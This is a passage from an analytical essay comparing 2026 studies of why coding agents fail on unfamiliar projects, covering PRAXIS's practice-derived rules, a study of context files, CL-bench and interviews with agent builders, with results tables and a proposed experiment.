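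In *PRAXIS*, Jiang and colleagues applied the diagnostic to the 131 functions of KoCo-Bench, which come from projects built on recent frameworks. Their agent, OpenHands running DeepSeek-V3.2, could read the whole project and solved 25 of the functions (19.1%). It solved about 30 when its prompt included the source code of everything that the correct answer calls. When the agent also explored the project and used its own summaries of what it had learned about that code, it solved only about one more function, a relative gain of 4.8%.

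After reviewing the agent's failures, Jiang and colleagues concluded that it lacked tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and organisational researchers later adopted it. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), Nonaka and Takeuchi argued that companies gain an advantage by turning what employees know from experience into something others can use.

### Two unwritten contracts

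The search-engine function described earlier is an example of what Jiang and colleagues mean. The engine finds passages for a language model to use in its answers. The agent followed the patterns in the code it had received, but its function broke two unwritten rules and failed every test.

One rule concerned embeddings, the vectors that the engine compares to find relevant passages. The project's code inserts each user's question into a fixed template before computing its vector, so the engine has to insert every stored passage into the same template for the vectors to match properly. The agent computed vectors from the plain passages instead, so its engine would still have returned results, but worse ones.

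The other rule concerned the shared directory, called a router. The agent passed the engine a callback, a function through which the engine reaches the language model, and the engine worked. But the stages that split up a question and write the final answer look up the callback in the router. The agent had not registered it there, so both stages silently fell back on a default model.

The agent never looked for either rule, and its log contains no sign that it suspected a gap. Jiang and colleagues argue that better search tools cannot solve this problem, because an agent has no reason to search for a rule it doesn't know exists.

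However, a developer could work out both rules from the code, although neither is written down. They would need to open the files containing the function that puts questions into the template and the stages that read from the router. The agent may therefore have lacked knowledge that comes only from experience, or it may not have looked in the right places.

### Practising on functions that already work

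PRAXIS tries to find such rules before the real work starts by having the agent rewrite functions that the project already contains:

1. A language model picks functions that carry the project's own business logic. The system adds functions that many others call, and functions that call many others.
2. A model writes a description and a set of test inputs for each function. The system keeps a function only if the inputs run more than 80% of its lines.
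3. The system deletes the body of the function, and the agent writes it again from the description.
4. The system runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and reports any differences. The agent can revise its version up to three times, and if the differences persist, it gets to see the original.
5. The agent turns what it learned into rules. Each rule states when it applies and what it requires, cites the evidence, and carries a confidence score between 0 and 1.

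The researchers kept the benchmark's own functions out of the practice set and hid their solutions from the start.

Step 4 compares only return values. A Shiftbook function that doesn't update the noticeboard might return the same value as the original, so practice wouldn't teach the rule unless the test also recorded what appeared on the board.

PRAXIS stores the rules on a dependency graph, a map of the project in which each function is a point. Two functions are linked if one calls the other or uses data the other produces. The data links matter for the router, because the function that should write to it and the stages that read from it never call each other. Each rule starts at the function it was learned from, and a language model decides whether to copy it to neighbouring functions, up to four steps away.

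When several functions teach the same rule, the system merges the copies and raises the confidence:

merged confidence = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…

Two copies of a rule, each with a confidence of 0.6, merge into one with a confidence of 0.84. The system shows the agent only rules that score at least 0.7, so neither copy would have appeared without the merge.

When a task begins, the agent receives the rules attached to the functions that call the one it has to write. Each time it searches, reads or edits a piece of code, the system adds that code's rules to the result, so the agent doesn't have to suspect that anything is missing. One version also adjusts its confidence in a rule after real tasks. If the agent uses a rule with a confidence of 0.75, the confidence rises to 0.80 when the task succeeds and falls to 0.60 when it fails. One failure with an unrelated cause could therefore hide a true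 rule.

### How much practice added

The table shows how many of the 131 functions DeepSeek-V3.2 solved in each setup. SWE-Agent and OpenCollab are other agent harnesses. Trace2Skill writes reusable advice from an agent's earlier attempts.

| Setup | Functions solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model without tools | 14 | 10.7% |
| OpenHands | 25 | 19.1% |
| OpenHands with Trace2Skill | 33 | 25.2% |
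| SWE-Agent | 34 | 26.0% |
| OpenCollab | 36 | 27.5% |
| OpenHands with PRAXIS, rules from reading instead of practice | 36 | 27.5% |
| OpenHands with PRAXIS | 42 | 32.1% |
| SWE-Agent with PRAXIS | 46 | 35.1% |

Jiang and colleagues also removed the other parts of PRAXIS one at a time. The agent solved 37 functions without the graph, 37 without the automatic delivery of rules, and 38 with rules in plain text instead of the structured format. Removing practice reduced the number solved the most, and they conclude that practice is essential because an agent cannot recover tacit knowledge by analysing the source code.

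The reported figures support a weaker conclusion. PRAXIS solved 17 more functions than OpenHands alone, and the version that only read the code solved 11 more than OpenHands alone, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without any practice. Practice led the other components by one or two functions, which could easily be chance.

The gain also varied greatly between models. In OpenHands, GPT-5.5's score rose from 16.0% to 42.8%, or from 21 functions to 56, while Qwen3.6-Plus's rose from 26.0% to 27.5%, or two more functions. On the bug-fixing tasks of AInsteinBench, the same method raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 27.2% to 31.2%. The agent fixed 5.4% of the cheminformatics bugs, up from none.

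To see what the rules contained, two engineers sorted a random sample of 75:

| Type of rule | Share |
|---|---|
| Business rules, such as how this project computes a reward | 34.7% |
| Patterns for using the project's functions | 24.0% |
| Unstated assumptions about inputs and outputs | 22.7% |
| Ways of handling errors | 14.7% |
| Matters of style | 4.0% |

The engineers rated the rules an average of 4.28 out of 5 for truth and 3.62 for how well the evidence could be traced. In a separate check of 50 tasks, the agent used the rules in 82% of them, and the rules helped in most of those.

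### Missing knowledge or weak exploration

The rules were mostly true and useful, but an agent that was better at exploring might have found them without practice. SWE-Agent and OpenCollab used the same model as OpenHands and had no stored rules, yet they solved 9 and 11 more functions. On the same benchmark, with the four fields weighted equally, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 34.2% and PRAXIS with DeepSeek-V3.2 reached about 37%. A good harness without practice therefore came close, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

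GPT-5.5's result is also odd, because without help it solved fewer functions than DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker model, in the same harness. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models with strong general ability but little training on these domains gain most from being given the missing rules. GPT-5.5 may instead have read too little of each project when run in OpenHands, so that the rules gave it information it could have found itself. Counting how many of the relevant files each model opened would help decide between these explanations.

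SWE-Agent's result is the strongest evidence that practice supplies something more. SWE-Agent already explored better than OpenHands, but PRAXIS still raised its result from 34 functions to 46, a gain of 12 compared with 17 for OpenHands. If the rules only made up for careless reading, SWE-Agent should have gained much less than OpenHands did.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that looks for a project's conventions without practice. It collects the project's stated and configured rules, infers others from patterns in the code, and checks each inferred rule against all the code it should cover. Each finished rule specifies what to do, which files it covers, when it applies and what the exceptions are. At the haulage company, RepoNorm might find that nearly every function that calls `reserve` also posts to the noticeboard, and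 check whether the remaining few have something in common. Running RepoNorm and PRAXIS on the same projects would show which conventions can be found only through practice.

### Near misses in ordinary projects

Khatri reached a very different diagnosis in July 2026 while investigating why context files seem to have so little effect. The experiment used 17 changes that maintainers had accepted into three Python projects: a package manager, a library for Google's Firebase service, and opshin, a compiler for a specialised language. The agents received a description of each change and the code from before it, and they succeeded if their code passed the tests from the real change.

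Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17 tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: with no guidance, with the project's AGENTS.md file in every prompt, and with a set of wiki pages it could open when it chose.

| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
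| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

For two of the projects, the wiki was at least ten times as long as the context file, but agents given the wiki did no better.

Khatri then examined near misses, attempts that failed no more than four tests, because supplying a single missing fact might have turned them into passes. In one, the agent built a complicated compiler optimisation but left a bug in it. In another, it had to renew a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. In the remaining two, it connected a check wrongly and handled a difficult problem with types badly. Khatri concluded that the agents lacked engineering skill and that no context file would have supplied it.

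In another 36 runs, both agents retried the two near misses that seemed most related to project conventions. The context file never turned a failure into a pass. On the login task, Claude Code succeeded in two of three attempts without guidance, one of three with the context file and none of three with the wiki.

These results show that the projects' own context files did not contain what the agents needed, but they are weaker evidence that the agents were missing no information. Khatri describes the gap in the task with the wrong check as "exact behavioral specification", which could just as well count as missing knowledge. If the Firebase library's developers always renew tokens in advance, the code behind the login failure also broke a convention. Khatri acknowledges that a file written for the task might have helped if it contained a fact that the agent couldn't infer.

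Context did change how one agent worked. The opshin file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the suite 2.44 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.67 times without it. This project knowledge saves time but does not make the code more correct.

### What 17 tasks can detect

Khatri simulated the experiment and found that it would detect a real 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point improvement 80% of the time would take between 120 and 200 tasks. PRAXIS raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 13 points, and an experiment of Khatri's size would probably miss a gain like that.

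Most of the 17 tasks could not show an effect, because an agent either always passed them or always failed them. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline for only one agent, which sometimes passed and sometimes failed them. Khatri suggests this could explain why earlier studies of context files disagreed, since each may have used tasks that were informative for some agents but not others.

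Khatri advises researchers to add tasks rather than repeat the same ones, and says that more repeats barely help. But in the simulation, going from three repeats to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. More tasks are still better, because they also show whether the result holds beyond a handful of changes.

The estimated differences were small, and on the four tasks that were borderline for Codex, it did better without guidance (58%) than with it (42%). The data show no sign of a large benefit from context files, but a moderate one is still possible.

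### When the text is in the prompt

Both experiments depend on what agents find in a code base. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the search and tests whether models can learn from a text they are given. Domain experts wrote 500 texts, averaging about 10,000 tokens, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Some texts describe invented things, such as the laws of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others alter real material or come from obscure sources. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so training had not taught it the answers.

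Each task has a checklist, with 16.6 items on average, and a model solves the task only if its answer satisfies every item. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models, solving 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. The scoring is so strict that a model that satisfied each of 17 items 95% of the time, independently, would solve only 42% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, although human checkers agreed with its judgements more than 90% of the time.

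Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had ignored part of the text in 55% of its failures and misapplied part of it in 62%, and many answers did both. One task supplied the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. The user wanted to send hazardous cargo in gusty wind and asked for a function that bypasses the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contains no such function. But the safe program it offered instead omitted the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone or the destination. The mistake resembles the forgotten noticeboard, except that here the prompt included the rule.

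Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined these failures more closely in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. In their runs, GPT-5.1 satisfied 76% of all checklist items but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. On 281 tasks it missed just one item, and about three-quarters of those missed items concerned a local rule about the answer, such as a required label, format or check. For example, a text might say that a log must contain a particular warning whenever an event number is skipped. The user's request doesn't mention the warning, so a model that concentrates on the request can leave it out.

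Nearly all of these rules (95.5%) could be traced to the text. None of twelve methods for searching the text or checking the answer raised the score by as much as a point. Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the text's rules before answering, check its draft against the list and repair it, which raised the score to 28.1%. With lists from other tasks, the score fell below the starting point, so the content of the list mattered and not only the extra steps.

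When asked for the rules, the model listed 94.4% of those on the official checklists, but it still failed 72% of the tasks. Most of the remaining problem must therefore lie in applying many rules at once, which is closer to skill than to knowledge.

By October 2026 the best reported score was still 28.1%, given in *Ask Before You Answer* (2026). *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reported 27.0% for Kimi K3 and 27.6% for Hy4-preview, both newer models, and showed that training can improve the ability to learn from context. It used public documents rewritten with different names and numbers, so that a model could not answer from memory, and kept only questions that needed the document. Training on about 10,000 examples raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.7% to 22.8%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 24.6%.

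The same training left the model's coding scores flat or slightly lower. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, went from 85.7% to 85.5%. Contest problems need no outside documents, so this result is weak evidence of whether the training would help with an unfamiliar library. CL-bench is also limited, because only a small part of it involves code.

### What developers never write down

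Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software work, then surveyed 80 more. Interviewees said that much of what an agent needs had never been recorded, including the reasons for a design, old constraints and project conventions. One described asking the original developer why some code looked the way it did, and added that "the model has no way to ask". Loading more of the project into the prompt didn't solve this and sometimes buried the important parts.

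PRAXIS cannot recover this stricter kind of tacit knowledge, because it learns from how existing functions behave and so finds only rules that are already in the code in some form. Suppose a Shiftbook function waits two seconds between bookings because an old payroll server loses requests that arrive faster. Practice would reveal the wait but not the reason for it, so an agent later asked to speed up the program might remove the wait.

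Lyu and colleagues asked the survey respondents to rate three remedies. About 84% thought it effective to write recurring knowledge into skill files or project rules, and about as many thought it effective to have the agent stop and ask a person when it reaches a gap. Keeping the context short and adding to it as the task develops was favoured by 73%. These are opinions from people who build agents, and nobody measured whether the remedies work. Of the 20 interviewees, 15 worked at large technology companies.

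*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes an attempt to write down everything coding agents needed to know about a project. Vasilopoulos, whose background is in chemistry, had Claude Code write a 108,000-line multiplayer game, along with about 26,000 lines of instructions and specifications for the agents. One document explained that the game saves permanent progress to disk but keeps temporary effects in memory. Confusing the two would corrupt a player's data. Agents used the document in 74 sessions over four weeks, and no bugs appeared in the save system. Vasilopoulos doesn't claim that the document prevented them, because there was no version of the project without it.

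Another rule in the project came from a bug. The code that synchronises the in-game shop between players sent all its messages by a method that sometimes loses them. That is reasonable for game data that changes many times a second, but it also lost the messages that open and close the shop, so some players saw a shop that wasn't there. Nobody could have recorded the rule before the bug appeared. Some of what experienced developers know comes from remembering what went wrong, and an agent that starts each session afresh has no such memories.

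### Different tasks or different labels

Each diagnosis may be right for its own tasks. KoCo-Bench tests whether functions fit into specialised projects, so an otherwise good answer can fail because it breaks an unwritten rule. Khatri's tasks came with descriptions of the change, and the agents completed more than half of them without guidance. The rest mostly required hard design work. In CL-bench, the texts contain all the information needed, so missing knowledge cannot cause the failures.

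Both coding studies tested GPT-5.5, which gained 27 points from the rules that PRAXIS found but showed no measurable gain from Khatri's context files. Since the model was the same, the difference has to come from the tasks, the harness or the content of the guidance. Content is a likely cause, because context files mostly describe how to build, test and format a project, while the largest group of PRAXIS rules concerned what the code is supposed to compute.

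But some of the disagreement is about how failures are classified. After reading failures, Jiang and colleagues blamed missing conventions and Khatri blamed weak engineering. Models, at least, are unreliable at this kind of sorting. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted known mistakes in successful agent sessions and asked models to identify the faulty step and the type of mistake. The types included missing information, information the agent overlooked, and actions that didn't match the agent's own reasoning. The best model working alone, GPT-5.1, was right 18.15% of the time. A system that first broke each session into structured steps reached at most 54%. Human experts may do better, but a second reader should still check a conclusion based on four near misses.

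### Results that would tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these causes without anyone having to label failures. Researchers would start with functions that an agent fails repeatedly because of a convention, and have the project's developers write that convention in one sentence. The agent would then try each function again with different kinds of help:

| Help that makes the agent succeed | Likely cause of the original failure |
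|---|---|
| None, even with the rule in the prompt | Engineering skill |
| Instructions to read all the code that uses the function's results | Weak exploration |
| Practice on similar functions, but not extra reading | Knowledge that appears only through use |
| Only the developer's sentence | Knowledge that the code doesn't contain |

The second and third rows would need the same token budget, because otherwise an agent that practised might do better only because it had read more of the project. Researchers would also need a group that receives true but irrelevant rules from the same project, like the mismatched lists in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, in case any extra guidance makes an agent more careful.

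The experiment should include several models and harnesses, because GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus responded so differently to the same method. The number of tasks matters even more. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point difference takes at least 120 tasks, and KoCo-Bench has 131 functions, many of which fail for reasons unrelated to an unwritten rule. Developers would have to write the missing sentence for perhaps two hundred failures, and in some projects the person who knew the rule will have left.
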